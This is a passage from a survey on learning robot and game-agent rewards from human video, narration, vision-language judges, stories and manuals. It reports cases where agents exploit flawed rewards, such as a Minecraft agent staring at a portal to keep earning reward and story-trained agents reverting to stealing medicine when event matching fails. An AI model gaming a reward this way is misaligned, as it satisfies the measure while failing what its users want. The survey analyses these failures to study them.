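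The table shows how often the arm succeeded at four tasks, such as putting a knife in a pot.

| System | Standard scene | With unfamiliar distracting objects |
|---|---|---|
| V-PTR | 24 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Without human video | 5 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Without the second phase | 7 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| VIP's features with the same robot training | 2 of 48 | 4 of 48 |

Human video and robot data each made a large difference, and neither could replace the other. The results for picking up unfamiliar objects are much weaker. Bhateja and colleagues write that V-PTR succeeded half the time, but their table lists three successes in nine attempts, the same result as with VIP's features.

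All the rewards in V-PTR come from the robot recordings. For a new task, the last three steps of each demonstration get a reward of 1 and every other step gets 0. If the task is to put a knife in a pot, the human video helps the arm find and grasp the knife, but the goal of putting it in the pot comes from the person who steered the arm during the demonstrations.

### Guessing the missing actions

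Schmeckpeper and colleagues mix human video directly into reinforcement learning. While the robot practises, a network learns to infer each action the robot took from the views before and after it. The same network then assigns a robot action to each step in the human video. To hide the difference between hand and gripper, they use domain confusion, as Stadie and colleagues did, along with some matched pairs of human and robot images. They give the last step of each video a reward of 10 and every other step a small constant reward, usually 0.

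A simulated robot needed half as much practice when it also learned from real videos of people pushing an object and opening a drawer. The pandemic prevented a test on a real robot. In a further pushing experiment, where the videos showed a simulated robot instead of a person, the researchers replaced the method's guessed actions or rewards with zeros. With every video action set to zero, learning started faster than with no video but ended at a worse policy. Setting every video reward to zero made learning slower than the full method, but the robot still reached the best policy. This comparison favours the zeros, because the true reward in that task is zero at nearly every step. The videos still helped without any information about which outcomes were good, because the robot was also earning true rewards from its own practice.

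*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used guessed actions to train a policy on a far larger scale. The team, mostly at OpenAI, chose the building game Minecraft because so many people upload videos of it. They paid contractors to play while a program recorded every key press and mouse movement. From 1,962 hours of these recordings, a network learned to identify the player's action at each moment. The network uses the frames after that moment as well as those before it, which makes the problem much easier than predicting what a player will do next. For example, if a menu has just opened, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. On recordings held back from training, the network identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

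The team then searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. A filter, trained on 8,800 images that contractors had sorted, removed footage with logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode. That left about 70,000 hours, roughly 36 times the amount of recorded play. The network labelled this footage with actions, and a second model, called a policy, learned to predict each action from the earlier frames alone.

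With no reward and no instructions, the policy cut down trees, swam, hunted animals and ate mushrooms. Collecting a log takes 60 attack commands in a row, so an agent that attacked half the time at random would manage it about once in 10¹⁸ tries. The policy was still much less productive than the contractors, building 0.19 crafting tables an hour to their 5.44. With further training on chosen footage, it learned to make stone tools. It then learned to make diamond tools through reinforcement learning, which required a reward that did not come from the videos. A skilled player needs more than 20 minutes and some 24,000 actions to make diamond tools.

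*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) describes the policy learned from the videos as generic and undirected, because Minecraft has no particular goal. It also notes that the policy's input covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds. A player who plans to build a house may spend ten minutes gathering wood, and few 6.4-second stretches would show what the wood was for.

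### First-person video in 2025 and 2026

Training robots on human video has since become a field of its own. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the part that uses cameras worn by people, in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation in the Era of Embodied Intelligence*. They divide the methods into four groups, according to what each takes from the video:

- demonstrations converted into a robot's form
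- explicit guidance, such as where to grasp an object, or estimates of progress and reward
- general visual features for a robot's policy
- codes for the change between frames, or models that predict what happens next

Intention-conditioned value functions fit best in the third group, though their training rule comes from reinforcement learning. Much recent work is in the fourth. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), for example, learns to predict video without actions and then trains on robot interactions, so the robot can compare the predicted results of possible movements with a goal. *DreamDojo* pretrains a similar predictor on first-person human video and adapts it to a robot's actions, but uses a separate value model to choose between those actions. In both systems, the user or another model must still decide which predicted future is good.

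In *Ego4WAM*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured what video without action labels adds. One branch of their model predicts future images and the other predicts robot movements. They trained the image branch on 15,000 hours of first-person video, then trained the whole model on robot demonstrations. They also tried 12,000 hours of video with estimated hand movements as action labels, together with about 90 hours of robot data. The table gives success rates on RoboDojo, a robot benchmark. The last row is the benchmark's leaderboard result for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose model.

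| System | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on human video | 3.83% | 1.25% | 8.25% | 1.67% | 0.75% | 3.15% |
| Video with action labels only | 7.00% | 3.00% | 16.25% | 5.33% | 0.50% | 6.42% |
| Video without action labels only | 7.67% | 16.25% | 17.50% | 5.33% | 0.50% | 9.45% |
| Unlabelled video, then labelled video | 8.33% | 18.00% | 20.50% | 6.33% | 0.75% | 10.78% |
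| Unlabelled video, with movements based on predicted images | 12.17% | 22.25% | 29.75% | 7.33% | 0.50% | 14.35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30.50% | 4.00% | 8.25% | 38.67% | 31.00% | 22.48% |

Pretraining on video without action labels raised the average success rate from 3.15% to 9.45%. It raised the average score on the benchmark's other measure, which gives credit for partial progress, from 6.39 to 14.13. The further increase in success rate to 14.35% also depended on a change to the model that let the movement branch use the predicted images.

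When Sun and colleagues expanded their action-labelled data from 500 tasks to 6,000, generalisation improved but precision fell as they added rarer tasks. They also still needed robot data. On a real robot that folded cloth, 100 robot demonstrations plus 500 human ones gave 80% success in familiar conditions. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same human data was not enough, but success returned to 80% when they first trained the model on the broad collection of action-labelled video.

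Wang and colleagues conclude that the value of video can't be judged from its amount alone. They recommend comparing first-person footage with an equal amount of other video, keeping the policy's design and training budget fixed. Sun and colleagues' baseline had no video pretraining at all, so the threefold gain may come partly from additional visual training of any kind. Wang and colleagues also review reward models trained on robot recordings and other mixed data, and find that feedback from these models helps robots learn. They note that this doesn't show whether feedback learned from first-person human video would help as much.

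### Skill or wants?

Nearly all the measured gains are in skill. In the maze, the toy kitchen and RoboDojo, the researchers or the benchmark set the task, and pretraining made the robot better at it. In the mathematics of intention-conditioned values, the features themselves need hardly favour one outcome over another. Suppose a reward function that gives 1 for a full cup is changed to give −1. For a given intention, every value and all d weights change sign, but the error bound stays the same because it depends on r². The features therefore describe the kitchen equally well for a person who wants the coffee and for one who wants to prevent it.

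These systems still learn something about what people want from human video. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues' policy cuts down trees because players want wood, and an untrained agent would almost never get that far. The policy has learned what players generally pursue, which can guide a later learner's search for rewards. But it does not show whether a particular player would prefer a house or a boat, and it copies players' mistakes as well as their aims.

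The RoboDojo scores for open instructions come closest to testing whether a robot can work out what somebody is asking for. Pretraining on human video made no difference to those scores, although precision improved thirteenfold. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra scored 31% on open instructions and 4% on precision. Sun and colleagues did not design their model to follow open instructions, so its failure doesn't show that pretraining on video can't help with them.

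None of these pretraining experiments fitted a reward model to human judgements, so they don't show how much feedback pretraining on video would save. A fairer test would keep the pretrained features fixed, fit a reward model to a few dozen human judgements, and check whether the model ranks new outcomes as people do. Leike and colleagues' hope that an agent with the right concepts would need less feedback depends on the result.

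## Learning from video and the words found beside it

Most of the methods so far get their goal from outside the footage. VIP needs an image of the result, and V-PTR needs ten demonstrations with rewards. But people who upload videos often say what they are doing. When a woman tells her viewers that she is about to descale the kettle, she states the purpose of the next few minutes, which the frames alone don't make clear. A learner that connects such words with pictures could accept a goal as a sentence instead of an image.

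Narration is a loose sort of label. People announce a step before they start it, or talk about their holidays while they do it.

### Minecraft videos and their transcripts

In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned narration into a reward for the game Minecraft. They collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos, totalling 33 years of footage and 2.2 billion words of English transcript. Uploaders supplied some of the transcripts, and YouTube's software transcribed or translated the rest.

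To find passages that matched the picture, the researchers searched the transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items in the game. They expanded each match into a passage of up to 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cut up to 16 seconds of video around a moment in that passage. This gave them 640,000 pairs of text and video. The clips total at most about 2,800 hours, roughly 1% of the video they had collected.

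Their model, MineCLIP, builds on CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on photographs and their captions. One network turns 16 frames of video into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Training is *contrastive*: it raises the similarity between a clip v and its own passage t, compared with the other passages in the same training batch. If s(v, t) is the similarity, suitably scaled, training makes this probability as high as possible:

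P(t | v) = exp(s(v, t)) / the sum of exp(s(v, t′)) over every passage t′ in the batch

The same calculation later provides the reward. A user writes a goal, such as "shear a sheep", and the program compares the agent's last 16 frames with this goal and with some wrong ones, such as "milk a cow". With N descriptions in all and a probability P for the right one,

reward = max(P − 1/N, 0)

Suppose there are three descriptions and the similarities are 2 for shearing, 1 for milking and 0 for digging. Then P = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665, and the reward is 0.665 − 0.333 = 0.332. If the agent wanders off and all three fit equally badly, P is 1/3 and the reward is 0. When Fan and colleagues used P alone, without subtracting 1/N, success at milking a cow fell from 64.5% to 8.6%.

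This reward worked for animals and monsters, which move about. When the goal was to find a portal, the agent tended to stop and stare at it, because a view of a portal matches the words well and keeps earning reward. For these goals, the researchers rewarded the change in P from one step to the next, much as VIP rewards the change in distance, so standing still earned nothing. The training data helps explain the staring, since a clip in which somebody mentions a portal probably shows one, whether or not the player goes through it.

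The table gives success rates for eight tasks that the game itself can check. All the agents received a reward for success, and those in the first two columns also received more frequent rewards.

| Task | With MineCLIP | With a hand-written reward | Success reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 52.3% | 0.0% |
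| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

MineCLIP averages 37%, the hand-written rewards 45% and the success reward alone 7%. Fan and colleagues call MineCLIP competitive with the hand-written rewards because a statistical test found no significant difference. But there were eight tasks with three training runs each, and results often varied by 30 points or more between runs, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference. MineCLIP's advantage over the success reward alone is much clearer. The hand-written rewards also used the exact distance to the animal, which MineCLIP had to infer from the screen.

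When ordinary CLIP replaced MineCLIP, the agent failed at all eight tasks, even the spider task. Fan and colleagues suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look so unlike real ones that CLIP's rewards were worse than no rewards. MineCLIP had therefore learned something from the videos that CLIP had not learned from photographs and captions.

Four further tasks, such as digging a hole and laying a carpet, have no built-in test of success. MineCLIP was used both as the only reward and to score the results, so the reported success rates of over 90% for those two tasks need a separate check. On 200 episodes per task, its labels matched people's almost perfectly. But a match on a fixed set of episodes doesn't guarantee accurate scoring of an agent trained to raise the MineCLIP score. The labels were also less reliable for bigger projects. For "build a house", their agreement with people's labels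 was 64 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

MineCLIP's reward carried over to a new task better than the policy did. Agents trained on the 12 tasks almost never managed to hunt a pig when told to, but after a little more training with the reward for that instruction, they succeeded 46% of the time.

Fan and colleagues also extracted 1,042 tasks from the titles and descriptions of tutorial videos, with a person approving and editing them. One was "grow cactus up to the sky", which few researchers would have thought of. It is direct evidence of something players want to do, whereas MineCLIP's score only estimates whether a clip fits a sentence that somebody has already chosen.

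### General models as judges

CLIP failed in Minecraft partly because of how the game looks. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP, without further training, to compute rewards for a simulated humanoid robot. The reward is the cosine similarity between g, the numbers CLIP produces for a written goal, and s, the numbers it produces for the current image. Verghese and Atkeson applied the same measure to movements.

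Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant detail by giving CLIP a neutral description, "a humanoid robot", beside the goal, "a humanoid robot kneeling". The numbers for the two descriptions define a line. If p is the point on that line closest to s, and every list is first scaled to length 1, the new reward is

reward = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²

At α = 0 this equals the original reward. A higher α moves the image towards the line, so features unrelated to the difference between the two descriptions, such as the colour of the floor, count for less. Most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either extreme.

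The robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate. It put its hands on its hips 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. One of the researchers judged the videos, an evaluation the team describes as basic and possibly biased. The robot could learn the five poses only with the largest CLIP model then available. In a simpler task with a car on a hill, training failed until the researchers gave the hill and the car realistic textures.

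A single picture can show a pose but not an action such as pouring or opening, so Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a pretrained model of video and language in *RoboCLIP*, also without further training. The user specifies the task with one video or one written description, and the video may show a person instead of a robot. They report two to three times the performance of competing imitation methods on robot tasks.

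Later models can answer questions about a video, so a researcher can ask one how far a task has advanced. According to *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), this works poorly when the frames are in order, because neighbouring frames are so alike. Its method, GVL, shuffles the frames and prompts the model to give each one a progress score, so the model has to use what each frame shows. GVL produced usable estimates for more than 300 real-world tasks, and a user can improve them by including examples, even human videos of other tasks.

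GVL depends on the model's ability to write down sensible numbers. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, avoid this by presenting the video so far with the statement that it completes the instruction. They then read off the probability that the model's next word is "True":

reward = ln p("True" | video so far, instruction)

If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 as a cup fills, the reward rises from −4.6 to −0.7. With the open model Qwen3-VL 8B, the scores followed the order of the frames far better than GVL's did, with a rank correlation of 0.87 against 0.22 on a large collection of robot recordings. The rank correlation is 1 if the score rises from each frame to the next. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better, at 0.57 against 0.43. Chen, Harrison and colleagues attribute this partly to Gemini's interface, which wraps every request in a conversation format. Such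 a format greatly reduced performance in their tests on open models.

A reward that simply rose with time would also get a rank correlation of 1. The researchers acknowledge that frame order alone cannot show whether a model has understood the instruction, so they also scored finished videos against wrong instructions. They report that the reward changes with the instruction.

### Tags, failures and comparisons

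Leike and colleagues' second route was to pay people to annotate existing video, which they priced at 50 million dollars for feature films. Researchers have since found several cheaper kinds of label, and the least detailed is an activity tag. Chen, Nair and Finn (2021), in *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, used crowd-sourced clips with tags such as "closing something", along with robot demonstrations of a few tasks. Their network, DVD, receives two videos and outputs a number R between 0 and 1, which should be high if both show the same task. For videos a and a′ of one task and b of another, training maximises

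ln R(a, a′) + ln(1 − R(a, b))

A user then shows the robot one human video of the task. The robot predicts what its camera would see after various sequences of actions and carries out the sequence whose predicted video gets the highest R.

On three simulated tasks that were absent from training, the robot succeeded 33% of the time when DVD had learned from robot videos alone. Adding human clips of nine activities raised this to 55%, but with twelve activities it was only 46%. On a real robot, human clips of six activities raised success at an unfamiliar task from 6 to 14 in 20 attempts. The tags identify clips that share a purpose, so the network can learn to ignore the hand, the room and the camera angle, but they don't teach it to tell a good attempt from a bad one. Chen, Nair and Finn also list having to tag every clip as a limitation.

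To tell success from failure, a reward model needs examples of failure, which collections of demonstrations lack. *RoboReward* creates them from recordings of robots completing tasks, each worth 5 out of 5, by having language models write new instructions that the same recording would satisfy only partly or not at all. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot scores 5 for that instruction, less for putting the pepper on a shelf, and 1 for cleaning the pot. *RoboReward* also cuts videos short to show unfinished attempts. Together with robot attempts that people had scored, this gave 45,072 training examples.

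When trained without the artificial failures, the smaller of the two models was off by an average of 1.45 points on the five-point scale. This was worse than its error before any training (1.03), presumably because so many of the recordings it was trained on had top marks. With the artificial failures, the error fell to 0.85.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a model on over a million recordings, mostly of robots but including human kitchen videos. The model learns progress from the frame order of successful recordings, as in earlier work. It also learns which of two recordings better fulfils an instruction, and nobody has to judge the pairs by hand. A program pairs a success with a known failure, or a recording of the right task with one of a different task. It can also run part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work, and count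 this as the worse recording in a pair.

The researchers tested several reward models on 976 new recordings. The first column below measures whether scores rise through a successful recording. The second, Kendall's τ, measures whether failed, partly successful and successful attempts are ranked correctly. It is 1 if every pair is ranked correctly and 0 if the order is no better than chance.

| Reward model | Order within a success | Order between attempts |
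|---|---|---|
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robometer, trained on frame order only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons but no failed recordings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, with failed recordings too | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Frame order alone gave an almost perfect score in the first column but a τ of only 0.31, which means that about a third of the pairs were in the wrong order if there were no ties. Adding comparisons and failures more than doubled τ and barely changed the first column. The rewards that other researchers computed from unlabelled human video rely on much the same signal as the frame-order model, so they probably share its weakness.

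About 70% of the improvement came before the model had trained on any failed recordings. Creating reversed videos and mismatched instructions requires only successful recordings and a description of each, and much internet video has something close to a description in its title or narration. These experiments did not test whether the method works as well on internet video. Reversal would also fail for some activities, such as stirring soup, which look much the same backwards.

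TOPReward's correlation of 0.40 is far below the 0.87 that Chen, Harrison and colleagues measured, although the two teams used different recordings and slightly different kinds of correlation. TOPReward, RoboReward and Robometer each came first on the benchmark that its own developers built, so none of the rankings is very reliable.

Practice on real robots is a better test. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Robometer's rewards to raise a robot's success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, while RoboReward's rewards raised it to 55%. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

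### Errors that a labelling model passes on

*RoboReward* compared 22 models on 2,831 recordings. A person had checked every score and discarded the examples that seemed wrong. Each model scored the recordings from 1 to 5, and the table shows the average error for some of the models. RoboArena is the part of the test whose original scores came from people rating real robot attempts.

| Model | Rank | All recordings | RoboArena only |
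|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, from which RoboReward 8B was made | 7 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 22 | 1.61 | 1.44 |

No model was reliable on every set of recordings. GPT-5's error ranged from 0.21 on one set to 1.37 on another. The outside models all date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

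GPT-5 mini's second place, ahead of the larger GPT-5, is somewhat suspect because the same model described the videos, planned the false instructions and approved the resulting scores. The people who checked the test examples also saw its reasons. GPT-5 mini loses its lead over Qwen3-VL 8B on RoboArena, where it had no part in the scoring. RoboArena differs in other ways too, such as using only one type of robot, but the result is consistent with the rest of the benchmark partly measuring agreement with GPT-5 mini.

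The artificial failures raise the same doubt. They cut the 4B model's overall error by 0.6 points but made no real difference on RoboArena (0.80 without them, 0.81 with them). The team argues that RoboArena's own failures are enough for that one robot but too narrow for the others. The model may also have learned the labeller's way of scoring, and the benchmark can't distinguish between the two explanations.

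The labels evidently contain some information. With RoboReward 8B as the judge, a robot arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at placing a toy monkey on a towel and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. The success rates reached 75% and 90% with rewards from a human judge, but only 10% and 45% with rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model made for robotics.

A labelling model could pass on errors like Gemini's. Gemini gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut. When asked to describe the video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled. It named the objects correctly but described the usual ending instead of the one in the video. If such a model labelled training data, it would mark near misses as successes, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn to do the same. A second check by the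 same model might well repeat the mistake. In RoboReward's training data, GPT-5 mini checked labels that it had helped to write, and people verified only the test examples.

Some errors come from the labelling model's instructions and would remain even if the model saw everything correctly. RoboReward's scoring guide grades only the final state, regardless of how long the robot took. It treats some requirements as minor, such as keeping a cloth under the object, so a robot that puts a cup in the right place but loses the cloth still gets 4 out of 5. The cup's owner may care more about the cloth, but a reward model trained on these scores will rate the robot as nearly perfect.

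## Norms and goals learned from stories and manuals

Someone who sends a robot out for medicine wants it to pay for the medicine, but probably wouldn't think to say so. A reward for bringing the medicine home leaves this out. Such rules are hard to write by hand. In a talk summarised by the National Academies, Mark Riedl objected that even Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics never clearly define "harm". But he told the magazine Vice that people's collective works show their values.

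In *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents*, Riedl and Harrison (2016) proposed that a machine could learn a culture's unspoken values from its stories. A story about an errand shows which steps people take and, by omission, which shortcuts they avoid. It may also show what happens to someone who takes a shortcut. In a report by the radio station WABE, *Ga. Tech Scientists, Don Quixote Teach Robots Human Values*, Harrison adds that it would take a great many demonstrations to teach values, whereas stories are plentiful.

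### From many stories to one reward

The method described in *Towards Learning From Stories* (Harrison and Riedl, 2016) starts with many short accounts of the same errand. A program groups sentences with similar meanings, so that "she paid the pharmacist" and "Ann bought the pills" count as one event, and discards sentences that fit no group. It then compares the events in pairs to build a *plot graph*. The graph records which events must come before others, which pairs never occur in the same story, and which events are optional.

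A plot graph usually allows more stories than anybody wrote. The program lists them all in a *trajectory tree*, where each branch is one possible story and the agent's position shows what it has done so far. The agent earns a reward whenever it carries out an event that comes next on some branch:

reward = base reward × share of the stories that contain the event

With a base reward of 10, an event that occurs in half the stories gives the agent a reward of 5. Any other step brings a penalty of 1. Without the tree, an agent could walk in and out of the bank forever and collect a reward each time.

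Harrison and Riedl treat the stories as a range of acceptable behaviour, and the agent can choose whatever in that range suits its surroundings. The reward doesn't have to explain every story, as it would in inverse reinforcement learning.

The story reward was tested in Pharmacy World, a simple grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home medicine, preferably the strong kind. The honest way to get it is to have a medical examination, collect a prescription, withdraw money and buy the medicine. Stealing it takes the fewest actions, so an agent rewarded only for the result would tend to steal. After 200,000 practice rounds with the story reward, the agent bought the medicine. The examination fails a quarter of the time, and when neither the doctor nor the clinic provided a prescription, the agent bought the weak medicine.

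Harrison and Riedl did not collect the stories for this test from the public. They drew the plot graph by hand, generated 213 stories from it and matched the events to the agent's actions themselves. None of the stories included theft. The test shows that a reward based on suitable stories can favour honest behaviour, but the program did not have to learn honesty from prose that people had written.

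### When the agent goes back to stealing

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl asked 83 people to watch replays of agents in Pharmacy World. Viewers compared the story-trained agent with one rewarded only for getting home with medicine. In 108 comparisons, they found the story-trained agent more humanlike 74 times and the other 20 times. They preferred an agent modelled on human players to the story-trained one by 42 to 14, with 35 ties. After a failed examination, the human players kept trying for a prescription, but the story-trained agent stopped at the bank before seeing the second doctor.

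The researchers also simulated mistakes in matching story events to actions. Buying takes two actions, asking and paying, while stealing takes one. The table uses an assumed value of 5 for the event "buy the medicine".

| How the program matches the event | Ask, then buy | Take without asking |
|---|---|---|
| To buying | −1 + 5 = 4 | −1 |
| To nothing, so the event drops out | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 |
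| To both buying and picking up | −1 + 5 = 4 | 5 |

In the last two cases, stealing earns more. The agent did return to stealing when the researchers deleted an event for buying medicine or withdrawing money. It also stole when a program that compared word meanings matched "buy strong drugs" to "pick up strong drugs", unless the reward for buying was high enough to make up for the extra step. In a comment reproduced in a forum post about the original paper, Riedl acknowledges that the system has not learned "do not steal" and "simply prefers to not steal".

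For another experiment, reported in a separate paper also called *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) paid members of the public to write stories about a bank robbery through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Because the workers were all given the same scenario, their stories were much more uniform than the stories people write for each other. Even so, the result depended heavily on how strictly the program matched events to actions. Raising the required similarity from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the number of usable plots from 2,936 to three.

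In the simulated bank, an agent rewarded only for getting the robber out with the money had him open the cash register, take the cash and leave. Harrison and Riedl counted this as a failure, because in every story the robber deals with the teller or the police. The story reward was supposed to make him carry out the robbery as the workers had described it. That makes sense in a video game, where a villain should be convincing, but the same method made the agent pay for its medicine. In both cases it rewards what usually happens in such stories.

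### A comic strip that supplies its own labels

A learner needs examples of both good and bad conduct to distinguish what is good from what is merely usual. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) uses examples from *Goofus & Gallant*, a strip that has run in an American children's magazine since 1940. In each episode, Gallant behaves properly and Goofus behaves badly in the same everyday situation, so the characters' names act as naturally occurring labels. The strip also shows what not to do, which is difficult to demonstrate, as Frazier and colleagues point out.

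They took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the characters' names with pronouns and trained several classifiers on half of the sentences. The best classifier, based on the language model BERT, correctly classified 90.8% of the rest. Twenty people given the same task got 81.8% right. The correct answer was whatever the cartoonists had intended, and only the classifier had studied hundreds of their examples, so its higher score doesn't make it a better judge of manners.

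Frazier and colleagues then tried the classifiers on two other collections, one from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story ideas for writers, and one from fans' summaries of science fiction. Paid workers labelled the sentences, and the researchers kept only those on which the workers largely or fully agreed. XLNet in the table is another language model. The second column is calculated from the error rates Frazier and colleagues report.

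| Source of the sentences | Always guessing the commoner label | BERT, trained on the comic | XLNet, trained on the comic | Best result after further training on that source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 51% | 90.8% | 84.6% | – |
| *Plotto* | 74% | 74.1% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| Science fiction | 63% | 65.0% | 73.1% | 87.4% |

Without further training, the best accuracy on *Plotto* was no higher than giving every sentence the same label would achieve. The classifier had still learned something, since the rarer label was correct for about half the sentences that received it, compared with a quarter of all the sentences. On science fiction, XLNet beat the same-label baseline by ten points. Frazier and colleagues call this a strong *prior*, a starting belief that other evidence can correct. "Modest" would be more accurate than "strong", although a fairly small number of new labels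 improved the results considerably.

*Training Value-aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using A Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and Harrison, 2021) uses such a model to train agents. The agent receives one reward for performing its task and another, from the model, for behaving acceptably. This avoids drawing a plot graph for every errand, since a classifier can assess any action that someone can describe in a sentence. But Frazier and colleagues' classifier processes only one sentence at a time. "She picks up the medicine and goes home" describes acceptable behaviour if she has paid, which the classifier can't determine from that sentence alone.

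### One story about how to do it

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses just one story. The program turns the story into a set of simple facts, such as (you, drink, coffee), and keeps a similar set for the agent's world. The agent gets a bonus on top of the game's score whenever it makes a new fact true that also appears in the story, and another bonus for exploring. The program ignores the order of events in the story, so the agent finds out by trial and error which ones must come first.

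Peng and colleagues tested this on text games about everyday routines. In one, the player wakes up and has to get to work. Agents trained with and without the story always succeeded, but the story-trained agent also did things like eat breakfast, so it took 16.3 steps on average instead of 7.3. Its "commonsense score" was far higher, but this score was the bonus it had been trained to collect, so the opinions of outside readers are better evidence. For this game, 64% thought the story-trained agent showed more common sense and 9% preferred the other, though as few as ten people compared each pair of transcripts.

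In a fantasy game, Peng and colleagues wrote stories for a thief, an adventurer, a thug and a "bum". Readers compared an agent trained on the matching story with one trained on a different story. Between 58% and 73% picked the right agent, and the thug was the easiest to recognise. So the same technique can be used to train an agent to have breakfast or to behave like a thug, depending on the story the user chooses.

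### Reading the manual

Some of these difficulties don't arise with manuals, because their writers mean them literally and want the reader to succeed. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2023) used the original manuals of four Atari games. They cite an earlier agent that needed 80 billion frames, or about 100 years of continuous play, to learn *Skiing*, which people master in minutes.

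Their system first uses a small language model to search the manual's two or three pages for answers to general questions, such as what the objective is, and to questions about particular objects, such as what happens when the player hits a ghost. A larger model then receives these answers along with the question "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" The agent gains 5 points each time it touches a ghost if the larger model favours "yes", and loses 5 if it favours "no".

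The second stage matters because manuals leave conclusions for the reader to draw. The *Skiing* manual mentions that hitting an obstacle loses the player time and, elsewhere, that the aim is to finish quickly, but it never states that hitting a tree lowers the score.

In *Skiing*, the agent did 60% better than random play. It was about 50% behind the best existing agent but needed less than a tenth as many frames. In the other three games, the researchers made the task easier by reading the positions of objects from the simulator's memory instead of the screen, but harder by withholding the score until the end of each game. The table shows results for one type of agent, averaged over three runs.

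| Game | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| *Tennis* | −23.0 | −2.2 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 1,999 | 3,001 |
| *Breakout* | 2.1 | 10 |

When the games gave points as usual, the manual no longer raised the final score, though Wu and colleagues say it still sped up learning. The manual is therefore most useful when feedback is rare, as it is in most real tasks.

A fixed reward for each object is crude. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, ghosts are dangerous until the player eats an energy pill, and then she can eat them for points. An agent that loses 5 points at every contact still has a reason to avoid them. Norms have similar exceptions, and a classifier that sees one sentence at a time would miss many of them. A manual also doesn't determine its reader's goal. Wu and colleagues specified the goal themselves by including "if you want to win" in their question, but a parent playing against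 a small child may want to lose.

### Satire, successful villains and old norms

Norms are harder to learn from fiction than from manuals because writers of fiction often describe conduct they don't recommend. The plot graph in Riedl and Harrison's system rewards an agent for whichever events are common in the stories, so a large enough collection of heist stories would lead it to reward robbery. Innovation Toronto, a news site, describes the system as rewarding an agent for acting like the protagonist and not like the antagonist, but the plot graph doesn't identify a protagonist. Even a system that did would reward robbery if it learned from heist films, because their protagonists are thieves.

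Consequences were part of the case for learning from stories, but they don't reliably show which actions are good. None of the systems described here rewards or penalises an action because of what later happens to the character. A system that did would work on fables, where the liar suffers for lying, but it would wrongly reward fraud in novels where the swindler dies rich and respected. Readers of such a novel don't conclude that swindling is good, because they notice the damage to the victims and already disapprove of fraud.

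Satire depends even more on what readers already believe. In *A Modest Proposal* (1729), Jonathan Swift's narrator recommends, in the tone of a sensible reformer, that the poor of Ireland sell their children as food. A program that took the narrator as a model of good conduct would learn the opposite of what Swift meant. Readers recognise the satire because they know the proposal is monstrous, and a machine would need to know this too before it could learn what Swift meant from the text.

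One reply is that most stories are straightforward and will outweigh the rest. This is plausible for a rule such as "do not kill your neighbour", which stories from most places and periods support. It works less well where norms have changed, because more stories may reflect the older view. Frazier and colleagues left out *Goofus & Gallant* strips from before 1995 for this reason. They also removed racist and misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, which cut the collection from 1,462 plots to 900. They suggest retraining the classifier on other labelled stories to reflect another culture's values. Whose norms get written down at all is a separate problem.

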